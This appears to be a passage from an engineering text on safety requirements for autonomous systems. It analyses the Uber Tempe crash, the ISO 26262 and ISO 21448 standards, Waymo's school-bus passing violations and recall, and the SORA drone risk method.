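| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Two design rules produced the right-hand column. The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a typical goal for its class, which for a vehicle in a traffic lane was normally to continue along that lane. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded the earlier positions and, with no record of movement, usually predicted that the object would stay where it was. As Herzberg walked steadily across the road, the software switched between predicting that she would stay still and predicting that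 she would continue along the next lane as a vehicle or bicycle would.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around Herzberg to the right. That would have worked for a stationary object, but she was walking to the right, and 0.3 seconds later the gap had closed.

The software now registered an emergency, which Uber defined as needing a deceleration above 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³, to avoid a collision. In an emergency, the car first suppressed braking for one second, because Uber was concerned about false alarms and wanted to give the software time to check the hazard or the operator time to take over. The car did not signal to the operator that this second had begun. If braking within those limits could still prevent a collision after the second had passed, the car would brake within them. If not, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually,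 because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make an impact less severe.

The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact. The operator, who had looked up from her phone about a second before the impact, took the wheel with 0.02 seconds left. The car hit Herzberg at 63 km/h.

Removing the one-second suppression of braking would not have prevented the collision. When it began, the car was about 22 m from the point of impact. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, braking at once within Uber's limits would have reduced the impact speed to between 50 and 55 km/h. If braking had built up at 20 m/s³, the jerk limit Uber adopted later, the impact speed would have been below 40 km/h. To avoid hitting her, the software would have had to predict her path earlier.

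### What failed and what worked as designed

The car's computers recorded no sensor or system failure, and investigators found no mechanical defect that could have played a part.

| What happened | Fault or design? |
|---|---|
| Radar registered Herzberg from 107 m | Worked |
| The software never classified her as a pedestrian | An error, of a kind to be expected in a system under development |
| It discarded her earlier positions at each change of class | As designed |
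| It assigned her no goal of crossing the road | As designed |
| It suppressed braking for a second | As designed |
| It did not brake hard once it could no longer prevent the collision | As designed |
| Volvo's own emergency braking was off | As designed |
| The operator was looking at her phone | Against company rules |

Uber had switched off Volvo's system during automated driving because Volvo's radars used the same frequencies as Uber's and the brake unit could not decide between commands from two systems. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its system switched on, assuming ideal sensors. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three. Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, provides some independent support. On a closed track, a standard XC90 either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed significantly before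 hitting it.

### People who cross anywhere

The NTSB found that the system's design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", meaning people who cross outside a crosswalk. The software could not assign anyone the goal of crossing there. It could predict such a crossing from a person's observed speed and direction, but only if it continually classified that person as a pedestrian. It never classified Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle in the dark, as a pedestrian.

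The NTSB describes Uber's design but not its requirement documents, so we can only infer that nobody wrote the requirement. If somebody did, the design did not meet it. In the form that SACE recommends, the requirement might have read: "If a person is crossing the road ahead, at a crosswalk or anywhere else, then the car shall slow down or stop in time to avoid them."

This wording does not depend on how the software classifies the person. York's parcel robot did not need to recognise objects because it kept its distance from all of them. A car in traffic passes close to things, so its software has to predict which of them will move into its path. It can predict this from an object's movement even when the class is uncertain, provided it keeps the earlier positions. The requirement for the whole car therefore leads to one for the tracking software: "When an object's class changes, the software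 shall keep its earlier positions." Uber made this change after the crash and also had the software treat crossing the road anywhere as a possible goal for pedestrians.

The car's sensors and brakes were good enough to meet the requirement. At 72 km/h, with half a second to react and Uber's original braking limits, the car needs about 52 m to stop. The radar detected Herzberg at 107 m, which left more than two and a half seconds for the software to predict her path.

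Pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks were a familiar hazard. Bruce Landsberg, then the NTSB's vice chairman, noted in a statement attached to the report that over 70% of pedestrian deaths happen between intersections, away from crosswalks, and nearly 75% happen in the dark. On Mill Avenue, the central reservation had a brick path that appeared to lead to the road, although signs prohibited crossing there. The nearest crosswalk was 116 m away. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers. Uber trained its operators for such encounters on a closed course, using motorised dummies.

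Uber had therefore found the hazard and prepared the human for it, but not the software.

One explanation is that people take some requirements for granted. Nobody has to tell a learner driver that pedestrians might cross anywhere. Arizona's traffic law requires drivers to take due care to avoid "any pedestrian on any roadway", and requires pedestrians outside a crosswalk to give way to vehicles. Drivers know that people break the second rule, and slow down for them. Software lacks this knowledge unless developers add it. If they include only the traffic rules, they treat pedestrians' legal duty to give way as an environment assumption. That assumption is least reliable for the people most at risk. Tests found a level of methamphetamine in Herzberg's blood that strongly indicates impairment, and in 6 of 15 fatal pedestrian crashes that the NTSB had examined for an earlier study, alcohol or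 other drugs had impaired the pedestrian's decisions.

After the crash, Uber and the city of Tempe changed the agent, the task and the environment. Uber rewrote the software and limited its tests to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 40 km/h. At 40 km/h, a car braking at 7 m/s² stops in less than a third of the distance it needs at 72 km/h. Tempe replaced the brick path with rocks that are hard to walk on.

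### ISO 26262: ratings for malfunctions

The car industry's main standard for hazard analysis is ISO 26262, which covers faults in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. Engineers first define an "item", a system or group of systems that performs a vehicle function such as steering or emergency braking. They then imagine how the item could malfunction, combine each malfunction with driving situations, and rate the results on three scales.

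| Scale | What engineers judge | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | How badly people could be hurt | S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal) |
| Exposure | How often the vehicle is in such a situation | E0 (incredibly rare) to E4 (highly probable) |
| Controllability | Whether the driver or others could still avoid the harm | C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control) |

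The ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL, from A to D. If none of the three is zero, engineers can add them to find the level. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Below 7, ordinary quality management is enough. Engineers then write a safety goal for the hazard, and the ASIL determines how rigorously they must develop the parts that serve this goal.

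Suppose a computing fault delays braking while someone crosses in front of a car travelling at 70 km/h. Plausible ratings are S3 for a fatal injury, E3 for a fairly common situation and C3 if nobody can intervene, which total 9, or ASIL C. If engineers assume that an attentive supervisor will brake, they may lower controllability to C1, which reduces the total to 7, or ASIL A. C1 means at least 99% of drivers could avoid the harm. The Tempe operator spent 34% of her driving time, excluding stops, looking down towards her phone, so C1 would have been a badly wrong rating for her.

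Correct ratings would still not have produced the missing requirement. In Tempe, the software delayed braking for one second because Uber had specified that delay, not because of a fault. Developing the software to ASIL D would have reduced bugs but kept the same delay.

Engineers can apply the standard to a vehicle without a supervisor. Stolte, Bagschik and colleagues (2017) did so in *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle*, for a vehicle that protects roadworks on the hard shoulder of a motorway. Its task is narrow, but Stolte and colleagues point out that highly automated vehicles in general face an unlimited set of scenarios.

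The quality of the analysis also depends on the definition of the item. According to a feature in the trade magazine ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International, companies too often treat this definition as an editing job. The hazard analysis then becomes superficial too, and a company can argue that it has met the requirements even though it hasn't met their intent.

### ISO 21448: hazards without a malfunction

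ISO 21448 covers the "safety of the intended functionality", which concerns hazards that arise even though nothing has broken. ISO published a first version in January 2019, ten months after the crash, and the full standard in 2022. Engineers who follow the standard look for weaknesses in the specification, performance limits and reasonably foreseeable misuse. They also look for triggering conditions, the circumstances that turn such a weakness into dangerous behaviour.

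The Tempe crash has all of these:

- Weakness in the specification: the software could not give pedestrians the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk.
- Limit in performance: it could not settle on a class for a person pushing a bicycle.
- Foreseeable misuse: the operator watched a programme on her phone.
- Triggering condition: a person crossed with a bicycle, away from a crosswalk, in the dark.

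The standard divides scenarios according to whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers reduce the known hazardous scenarios by changing the system's design or restricting its use, and search for unknown ones through analysis and testing. Jaywalking was a known hazard at Uber, so the first and easier of these tasks would have covered it.

The neat fit is partly due to hindsight. Anyone can name the triggering condition after the crash, but an engineer in 2017 would have had to pick it out from thousands. Guide words alone would not have been enough. University of York's *Identifying hazardous system behaviour* describes an analysis of a lane-centring system in which engineers applied seven guide words to each of 24 functions, making 168 pairings. To identify hazardous events, engineers also have to combine guide words with descriptions of scenes. "Omission"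 applied to path prediction reveals the danger to Herzberg only if one of the scenes has a person crossing between intersections. York's guidance describes choosing a suitable level of detail for such scenes as an open challenge. The roundabout decision table has the same limit, since somebody must first list the pedestrian as relevant.

Two simpler searches would probably have found her case. One is van Lamsweerde and Letier's exercise of negating each expectation. "Pedestrians cross at crosswalks" becomes "a pedestrian crosses somewhere else", and any driver could say how that might happen. The other is to use crash records to list the situations in which cars most often kill pedestrians, then check whether the design covers each one. Since most pedestrian deaths happen away from crosswalks, that scenario would come near the top of the list. A search limited to Mill Avenue's records would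 have missed it, because they showed no pedestrian injuries or deaths in ten years.

### Defining the function through the analysis

Eighteen months before the crash, in *Defining Autonomous Functions Using Iterative Hazard Analysis and Requirements Refinement*, Warg, Gassilewski and colleagues (2016) criticised the way ISO 26262 divides up a vehicle. They argued that the 2011 edition treats each item as a complete scope for safety and leaves the driver responsible for everything outside the items. This works as long as there is a driver, but a self-driving car has to be safe the whole time, so its functions together must cover everything the driver used to do.

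Uber's design had gaps of this kind between functions. Path prediction could handle a jaywalker if the pedestrian's classification stayed steady, emergency braking could wait a second if the operator was watching, and Volvo's system could be off if Uber's software replaced it. Each depended on something that another part of the system, or the operator, did not reliably provide.

Warg and colleagues propose making the item definition an output of the hazard analysis instead of an input. The steps below follow their proposal, with details from Tempe added as an illustration.

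1. Engineers start with a rough account of what the car must do by itself, such as driving the Tempe loop at up to 72 km/h, by day and by night.
2. They use generic trees of operating situations and hazards to widen the search. The branch "person on the road" might divide into "at a crosswalk" and "elsewhere", and the hazard tree might contribute "the car does not slow down".
3. The combinations make a long list of hazardous events. Engineers classify them to find the "dimensioning" cases, the ones that determine how capable the design has to be. A person who crosses away from a crosswalk, in the dark and with a bicycle, is harder for the software than one who crosses at a signal in daylight, so the first would be a dimensioning case.
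4. They write the resulting requirements into the definition of the function, and repeat the analysis with this fuller definition.

The aim is to avoid dangerous failures caused by specifying the normal function too narrowly, which describes Tempe well. As in York's spiral, the analysis keeps revising the description it started from. However, a tree helps only with the situations its branches cover. A generic tree has an advantage here because engineers can reuse it and add what other projects have learnt, while a tree that one team draws for one car may omit the same situations that the car's design does.

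Dimensioning cases can also differ between parts of a car. The person with the bicycle sets the requirement for tracking, while someone stepping out from behind a parked van sets the requirement for speed. If engineers keep only the worst case, they may miss one of these requirements.

### The supervisor as part of the agent

Uber relied on the operator to avoid hitting jaywalkers. She was as much a part of the system as the brakes, because the car depended on her whenever the software failed. In van Lamsweerde's terms, Uber turned a requirement on the software into an expectation on a person, so it needed evidence that people could meet that expectation.

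The operator's duties were to watch the road and the system, keep her hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake, intervene in emergencies, and record unusual events on a tablet. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond in time. In a police test on the same road at night, a driver could see an officer in dark clothing from 194 m away. The test driver was moving at 8 km/h and knew that somebody would be there, which made the officer easier to spot, but 194 m is far more than the operator needed to respond in time.

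In practice, the operator looked down 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash. Her longest look away, 26.5 seconds, came on the same stretch of road during the previous lap. She had completed the route 73 times in automated mode. Research on aviation, industrial control and shipping consistently shows that people are poor at watching for an automated system's rare failures, and get worse as the failures become rarer. So Uber's expectation of the operator became less realistic as the software improved.

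An alarm alone could not have solved the problem. Suppose a supervisor who is looking elsewhere needs two seconds to look up, understand the situation and brake. At 71 km/h, with full braking of 9 m/s², the car then travels a further 21.5 m, which it would cover in about 1.1 seconds at its original speed. The alarm must therefore sound at least 3.1 seconds before the impact. Even an alarm at the start of the suppressed second would have come almost two seconds too late. The software also cannot sound an alarm when it has not detected a danger, which is when the supervisor matters most. The system therefore has to check, before anything goes wrong, that the supervisor is watching.

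Uber's changes after the crash amount to a list of requirements for a system with a human fallback.

| What the fallback needs | Before the crash | From December 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody watches the road | One operator, who also recorded events | Two operators, one of them only to watch and take over |
| Somebody notices if the operator stops watching | A camera whose recordings supervisors rarely reviewed | A camera system that sounds a chime after several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor |
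| The operator can stay alert | Up to ten hours' driving, with a break after at most four and a half | Up to four hours in the driver's seat per shift, with a break after two |
| The car acts if the operator does not | One second of suppression, then hard braking only if it would prevent a collision | Immediate braking, even if it can only soften the impact; Volvo's system stays on |

Uber put two operators in each test car until the autumn of 2017. It then gave the cars a tablet that made recording easier, and moved to one operator so that it could run more cars. Uber had treated the second operator as a note-taker, but that person also helped watch the road and discouraged the driver from watching television. Nobody had written down either function as a requirement, so Uber could remove both without noticing.

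Cars on sale to the public can have the same weakness. In January 2018, a Tesla with Autopilot on hit a parked fire engine in Culver City, California, injuring no one. ISHN's *Tesla driver relied too much on Autopilot, crashed into fire truck* reports that investigators blamed both the driver, for being inattentive and relying too much on Autopilot, and the system, for letting him disengage from driving.

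### Was the decisive failure organisational?

The probable cause the NTSB names is the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone, rather than the missing requirement. Among the contributing causes, it lists Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency, all of which it attributes to a poor safety culture. It also lists Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

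There is a good case for this reading. Uber's self-driving division had over 1,000 employees but no safety department, safety plan or dedicated safety manager. The head of operations also managed safety, without experience in it. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules, although it checked the recordings only occasionally. Uber already knew about jaywalkers, so a better method of finding hazards would have revealed nothing new. It lacked someone with the authority to insist that the software handle jaywalkers or that operators be watched.

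The organisational reading explains why nobody acted on the hazard, but it does not replace the account of what the car did. In Uber's simulation of the crash with software from September 2018, the car classified Herzberg correctly at 88 m, began to brake more than four seconds before the original time of impact and avoided her without any help from an operator. A developer's simulation of a crash it has already studied is weak evidence about other crashes, but it suggests that the right requirement, properly implemented, could have saved her even with the same distracted operator and managers.

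An attentive operator would probably have saved her too, and the Volvo braking system would have done so in most of Volvo's simulations. Since any one of the three safeguards might have been enough, it makes little sense to call one failure decisive. But they differ in how well they would protect future pedestrians. An operator protects people only while paying attention, and there will be no operator once the company removes the driver's seat. The NTSB's first contributing cause, inadequate risk assessment, also covers much of what engineers call elicitation. Uber already had the facts about jaywalkers in its training programme, and a sound risk assessment would have added them to the software requirements.

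## Robotaxis and stopped school buses: requirements revised after deployment

When an American school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and extends a stop sign, and other drivers have to stop and wait. Every state has this rule, so the requirement was already known. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving unit, intended its driverless taxis to obey it. In the autumn of 2025, the taxis repeatedly stopped or slowed for school buses and then drove past while the signals were still on. Waymo changed the software in November, but the violations continued.

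### A fix, a recall and more violations

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo releases software with a new way of predicting what other road users will do, and deploys it widely in mid-September |
| 22 September | First event that Waymo later traces to this software; on the same day, a Waymo car drives around a stopped bus in Atlanta |
| 17 October | The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, opens an investigation |
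| 5–17 November | Waymo installs a fix in all affected cars |
| 1 December | A Waymo car passes another stopped bus in Austin, Texas |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall of 3,067 vehicles |
| 12 January 2026 | A Waymo car in Austin passes a bus after a remote worker gives it a wrong answer |
| 23 January | The NTSB, which investigated the Tempe crash, opens its own investigation |
| November 2026 | NHTSA opens a query into whether the fix was adequate |

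Most of the autumn dates come from Waymo's own account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The recall took no cars off the road, because Waymo owns them all and had already updated them.

The Austin school district has cameras on its buses. In a letter of 20 November, Austin ISD (2025) counted 19 violations by Waymo vehicles since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. It complained that five had occurred after 5 November, when Waymo assured the district that software updates were in place. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* dates all 19 between 19 August and 14 November. Waymo was still installing the fix on 14 November, so some of the cars in those five violations may have had the old software.

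That explanation does not account for the later cases. On 1 December, a car passed a bus that had been flashing its red lights for nearly a minute, according to the district's police chief in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the count had reached 24 by mid-January. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports another nine cases in Atlanta since May 2025.

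Waymo attributed only 12 citations to the defect described in the recall. Even if all 12 came from Austin, seven of the first 19 violations there would remain unexplained. Some of those seven may have happened before the August release reached most of the fleet. The defect was therefore probably one of several causes.

NHTSA has not yet decided whether the fix was adequate. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), NHTSA's query covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the incidents the agency identified happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

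### What was incomplete

The legal rule was clear. Texas law, as cited in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), requires drivers to stop and remain stopped. Waymo's cars often stopped but then drove on while the law still required them to wait.

According to the recall report, this happened because Waymo had also designed its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. After the August release, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way, and the car drove on to clear the path. A rule of this kind makes sense, since a stationary robotaxi can block traffic, as Waymo cars did when they froze during a power failure in San Francisco in December 2025 (Lung and Carlson, 2026, *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*).

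Each rule was reasonable on its own, but the design did not effectively prioritize between them when both applied. This caused no visible harm until Waymo changed the prediction method. In York's spiral, that change would have triggered another round of hazard analysis, which might have exposed the conflict if the analysts had included a school bus loading passengers among their scenarios.

A stopped bus can also look different from what the designers expected. In Atlanta, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), a Waymo car approached a bus from a side street on the bus's right. It stopped, then drove around the front of the bus near students who were getting off, and down the other side past the stop arm. Waymo said that the bus was blocking a driveway and that its lights and stop sign were not visible, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally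 pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. If so, the car's behaviour depended on the false environment assumption that a car can see a bus's signals whenever it has to stop for the bus. The bus had also extended a crossing arm, a bar that keeps children from walking close to the front bumper. A better requirement might have the car treat an extended crossing arm, or children around a stationary school bus, as a reason to wait.

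In the first event described in the recall report, on the same day, a car slowed to 8 km/h and then proceeded. The report does not name the city, so this may have been a different car.

Local differences in the law are a possible but unconfirmed cause of the violations. Many states let oncoming traffic continue when a median divides the road, so a car needs both the state's rule and the layout of the street to decide whether to stop. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo whether its approach to school buses varied by place. It also asked about every phase of a bus stop, from when the stop arm begins to extend until loading has finished. The recall report does not attribute any violation to a wrong local rule.

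### A wrong answer from Michigan

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, a road without a median, and extended its two stop arms. A Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. According to the NTSB, three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed, and the worker, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo drove past the extended stop arms, and the car behind it followed.

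As Waymo describes it, the November fix stops the software from putting the rule about priority vehicles above the rule about waiting, but does not cover a case where a person tells the car that it has no reason to wait. The update's other school bus improvements, which the recall report does not specify, did not prevent this violation either. Waymo relied on what van Lamsweerde calls an expectation, in this case that a remote worker would answer correctly. The NTSB's preliminary report does not explain why the worker answered wrongly.

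Waymo could not just tell its cars to wait until a school bus's signals turn off, because a bus may break down with its lights flashing or a police officer may wave traffic past. Somebody then has to let the car proceed, and NHTSA asked Waymo which criteria its software and remote workers use to decide this.

### From a field report to a release

To turn an incident into a requirement, engineers look for the scenario they left out or the assumption that proved false. They then write or reword a requirement, test the changed software and release it. The table applies these steps to the two known causes. The assumptions are inferences, and the wording and test suggested for January are illustrations.

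| Step | Autumn 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | Cars stop or slow for a bus, then go before its signals are off | A car stops, receives a wrong answer and goes |
| False assumption | The rule about priority vehicles will not make a car leave while a bus is loading | Remote workers can tell whether a bus's signals are on |
| New wording | Clearing the way for a vehicle does not take priority over waiting for a school bus | A remote answer does not release the car while its sensors detect an extended stop arm |
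| Tests | "Successful validation", without details | Remote workers judge recorded bus stops, some with signals that are hard to see |
| Release | 5 to 17 November | Not specified in Waymo's statement of November 2026 |

Both new wordings apply to parts of the system, and neither replaces the requirement on the whole car: "While a school bus for which the car must stop has its red lights flashing or its stop arm extended, the car shall remain stopped." Programmers need the narrow requirements to know what to change, but testers need the broad one because a car can meet every narrow requirement written so far and still pass a bus for a reason nobody has thought of.

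Engineers rerun old scenarios on each new release to check that everything that used to work still does. To catch rare failures, these regression tests need very many approaches to stopped buses. In December, Waymo took two cars to Austin and tested them for four hours with seven buses of different makes, according to an article held by the Oregon Legislature. Suppose a car wrongly passes one stopped bus in 1,000, and the session included 60 approaches. The chance of seeing no failures would be 0.999⁶⁰, or 94%. Engineers would need about 3,000 approaches for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The district official quoted in the article said two or three more violations followed the session.

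Waymo could get enough bus stops by replaying recordings from its fleet, which it says encounters thousands of school buses a week. But replaying them with only the car's software would not have revealed the failure of 12 January, because a person was also involved.

### Did the fix work?

The Austin district counted five more violations between mid-November and mid-January. If the schools were closed for three of those weeks, the earlier rate of 1.5 a week would have produced about nine violations in the remaining six weeks or so. Even if that rate had not changed, there would be about a one in nine chance of seeing five or fewer. The fix may have prevented almost half of the expected violations, or the drop may be due to chance. Determining which would also require knowing how many stopped buses the cars met in each period.

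For the same reason, NHTSA's statement that most incidents came after the fix does not prove that the cars got worse. By November 2026 the cars had been running the fix or later software for nearly a year, while the faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months. The statement does show that violations continued after Waymo fixed the fault it had identified.

Waymo's record of no citations since March is encouraging, but violations lead to citations only if someone records them. Austin's bus drivers had not reported any. The district's assistant police chief explains in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* that the district found them by reviewing its camera footage after the news from Atlanta. A district without such cameras might find nothing. The eight months since March also include the summer holidays, when fewer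 school buses run.

### Requirements that fall behind the software

When software changes often, its written requirements can become outdated. Saeeda and Abraham (2026), in *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, use the term "requirements debt" for requirements that are incomplete, ambiguous, inconsistent or out of date, and that later cause rework and loss of quality. Between March and June 2025, they interviewed 13 practitioners, mostly from the car industry, and three researchers for about an hour each. They sorted more than 800 passages from the transcripts into themes.

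The interviews suggest that the debt builds up in several ways. A new capability, such as predicting what other road users intend, brings expectations about accuracy and timing that nobody writes down, so no test covers them. Developers retrain models faster than anybody can verify the new behaviour. Regional rules split a requirement into several versions, and a later software change may reach only some of them.

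Saeeda and Abraham attribute the debt less to negligence than to AI development moving faster than requirements work. Their study design cannot show how common the debt is or whether it has caused accidents. They also find debt behind almost every changing requirement, from timing to transparency, which makes it hard to tell which debts are dangerous. They recommend a register of overdue checks, but it would have helped Waymo in August only if somebody had realised that whether its cars waited for a stopped school bus depended on the prediction method.

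In *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026) propose a life cycle for the safety argument in a safety case. They derived six requirements for this life cycle from the literature and from experts, and divided it into three phases. Engineers start with a general framework, then adapt it to one vehicle and its operating domain, and after deployment use field data to keep it valid.

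In the last phase, engineers attach measurable indicators to the claims. Loba and colleagues give the example of an automated truck that must not operate in heavy snow, where the indicator is how often the truck fails to detect such snow. If the rate crosses a threshold, engineers look for the cause. They may then correct an assumption or the threshold, restructure the argument, or repair the general framework so that later projects benefit. They may also have to change the truck or restrict its domain.

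For Waymo, a suitable indicator would be the number of violations per 1,000 stopped buses. Another could be how often remote workers answer wrongly, which might have exposed that weakness before 12 January. Allowing a company to adjust a threshold is risky here, because it cannot relax a legal duty by tolerating more violations. Loba and colleagues illustrate their process with one small argument and have not tested the process on a fleet.

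### Learning on public roads

Loba and colleagues insist that a safety argument must stay valid for as long as the vehicles are in service. Waymo's cars kept driving during the 56 days between the first known event and the end of the rollout. The Austin district asked Waymo to suspend service while children were getting on and off buses. In York's terms, this would have been a reduced operating domain, limited by time of day until the software was reliable. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo refused, saying its fixes were sufficient.

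Atlanta's school district told its bus drivers to open their doors only after making sure that Waymo cars had come to a complete stop, according to Axios' *Waymo cars passed Atlanta school buses at least 6 times* (2025). This instruction shifted part of a requirement on the car to bus drivers, who had no part in designing it. The check would not help much against a car that stops and then sets off again.

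None of the violations that Waymo and the federal agencies describe led to a collision, but there are too few of them to be reassuring. By the statistical rule used for the Bristol robot, 24 passes without a collision show only that the chance of a collision per pass is probably below one in eight.

### What a crash rate can show about one requirement

Waymo told CBS News that its cars have a fifth as many injury crashes as human drivers and a twelfth as many crashes that injure pedestrians. If these figures are right, they are a strong argument against taking the whole fleet off the road, since many passengers would travel with more dangerous drivers instead. They are a much weaker argument against the Austin district's request, which covered only a few hours of the school day.

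Crash statistics contain almost no information about school buses. Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week in October 2025, so Austin's 1.5 school-bus violations a week came to less than one per million miles. Because none caused a crash, Waymo's crash rate would have been the same if every car had waited for the bus. An average can also hide worse performance on a single requirement. A machine-learning engineer told Saeeda and Abraham that the main thing is to ensure that any regression "is justified by an improvement somewhere else". A release can meet that standard while being more dangerous to children at bus stops.

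A comparison limited to school buses would be more useful. Waymo's chief safety officer claims that its cars are safer around them than human drivers. In CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, he says that human drivers in Austin used to commit more than 10,000 violations a year. Over a school year of 36 weeks, that is about 280 a week, against 1.5 for Waymo in the autumn. Waymo's cars would have done better than human drivers only if they made up more than about 1 in 190 of the vehicles that met a stopped bus. The district has since reduced violations by human drivers, so the share would have to be larger. NHTSA asked Waymo how often each car had met a stopped bus, which is the figure the comparison needs. Even a favourable result would only show that Waymo's cars break the law less often than human drivers.

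The result also depends on where the comparison starts. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica, California, hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked car near her school. She had minor injuries. Blad reports Waymo's statement that the car braked from 27 km/h to less than 10 km/h before hitting her. Waymo also said that, in its model, an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 23 km/h. The model puts the human driver in "this same situation", which presumably means at the same speed when the child appears. An attentive driver might have passed the double-parked cars more slowly and stopped before reaching her. NHTSA is also investigating how the car should behave near a school at drop-off time.

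## Drone flights: requirements set by aircraft, ground and airspace

A company that wants to deliver parcels by drone in Europe can look up most of its safety requirements, whereas the teams in Bristol and York had to search for theirs. The company uses the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a method from the Joint Authorities for Rulemaking on Unmanned Systems (JARUS), a group of aviation regulators. SORA uses the aircraft's size and speed, the number of people under the route and the kind of airspace to determine a list of safety objectives and how strong the evidence for each must be. The current edition is 2.5, published as *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024).

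SORA applies to "specific" drone flights, the legal category between low-risk "open" flights and the riskiest, "certified" flights. The operator of a specific flight must assess the risk and obtain an authorisation. The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, adopted its own version of SORA edition 2.5 on 15 September 2025 through *Executive Director Decision 2025/018/R* (2025). In the EU, SORA is an "acceptable means of compliance", which means that authorities recognise it in advance as a way to meet the legal requirement for a risk assessment.

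The UK's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) adopted a national version on 3 March 2025 (*CAA Decision to amend Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material*, 2025). It too is only one acceptable means of compliance. The CAA revised it in July 2026 and set 1 October 2026 as the date for the amended main text (*Decision to amend and adopt revised Acceptable Means of Compliance*, 2026).

### From the route to a ground risk class

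JARUS wants drones to be no more dangerous to bystanders than crewed aviation. The limit is one death on the ground per million flight hours. For collisions with crewed aircraft, the limit is one per ten million flight hours where pilots avoid each other mostly by sight, and one per billion where air traffic control separates aircraft.

SORA has ten steps, and the operator begins by describing the flight. The operator marks out the space in which the drone will normally fly, adds a margin for recovering from trouble, and surrounds both with a buffer on the ground where the drone should come down if the crew loses control. A simple rule sets the buffer's width equal to the drone's height above the ground, so if the drone flies at 100 m, a village 80 m outside the margin counts as part of the route.

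In the second step, the operator uses JARUS's table to find the intrinsic ground risk class. The class depends on the aircraft's largest dimension, its maximum speed and the highest population density under the route and its buffer.

| People per km² | Up to 1 m and 25 m/s | Up to 3 m and 35 m/s | Up to 8 m and 75 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody except people involved in the flight | 1 | 1 | 2 |
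| Below 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Below 50 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Below 500 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Below 5,000 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Below 50,000 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Above 50,000 | 7 | 8 | Outside SORA |

A hypothetical delivery drone that is 2 m across and can reach 30 m/s falls in the middle column. It is in class 4 over farmland with 30 people per km² and in class 6 over a town with 3,000 people per km². If the farmland route crosses a single village with 300 people per km², the whole route moves up to class 5, which the operator can avoid by flying around the village.

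In the third step, the operator can subtract points for mitigations. Shelter lowers the score by one or two points if the drone would not break through the roof of an ordinary house. Flying only where and when few people are about lowers it by one or two, watching the ground during the flight by one, and softening the impact, for instance with a parachute, by one or two. Both example flights have one point subtracted for shelter, which leaves them in classes 3 and 5.

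Each point stands for roughly a factor of ten in risk. A simplified calculation shows how that turns into a demand on the aircraft. Let λ be the number of times per flight hour that the crew loses control, D the population density, A the area that a crashing drone endangers and s the share of people in that area whom it kills. Then the target requires

λ · D · A · s ≤ 10⁻⁶

Suppose a crash endangers an area of 100 m² and buildings protect nine people in ten. A crash in the town would then kill 0.03 people on average, so the crew may lose control no more than once in about 30,000 flight hours. Over the farmland, where the population density is a hundredth of the town's, the limit is once in about 300 hours.

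### Adding the airspace

Steps four to six deal with collisions with crewed aircraft. Air risk classes run from a to d according to how often a drone would meet such aircraft. Parts of Alaska and northern Sweden are so empty that they may count as class a. Operators can lower the initial class by restricting when and where they fly. The requirement to detect and avoid the remaining traffic rises from none in class a to high in class d. If the remote pilot can see the drone throughout the flight, JARUS accepts the pilot's lookout as meeting this requirement in every class.

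Step seven combines the two classes into a Specific Assurance and Integrity Level (SAIL), from I to VI, which represents how confident everyone must be that the flight will stay under control.

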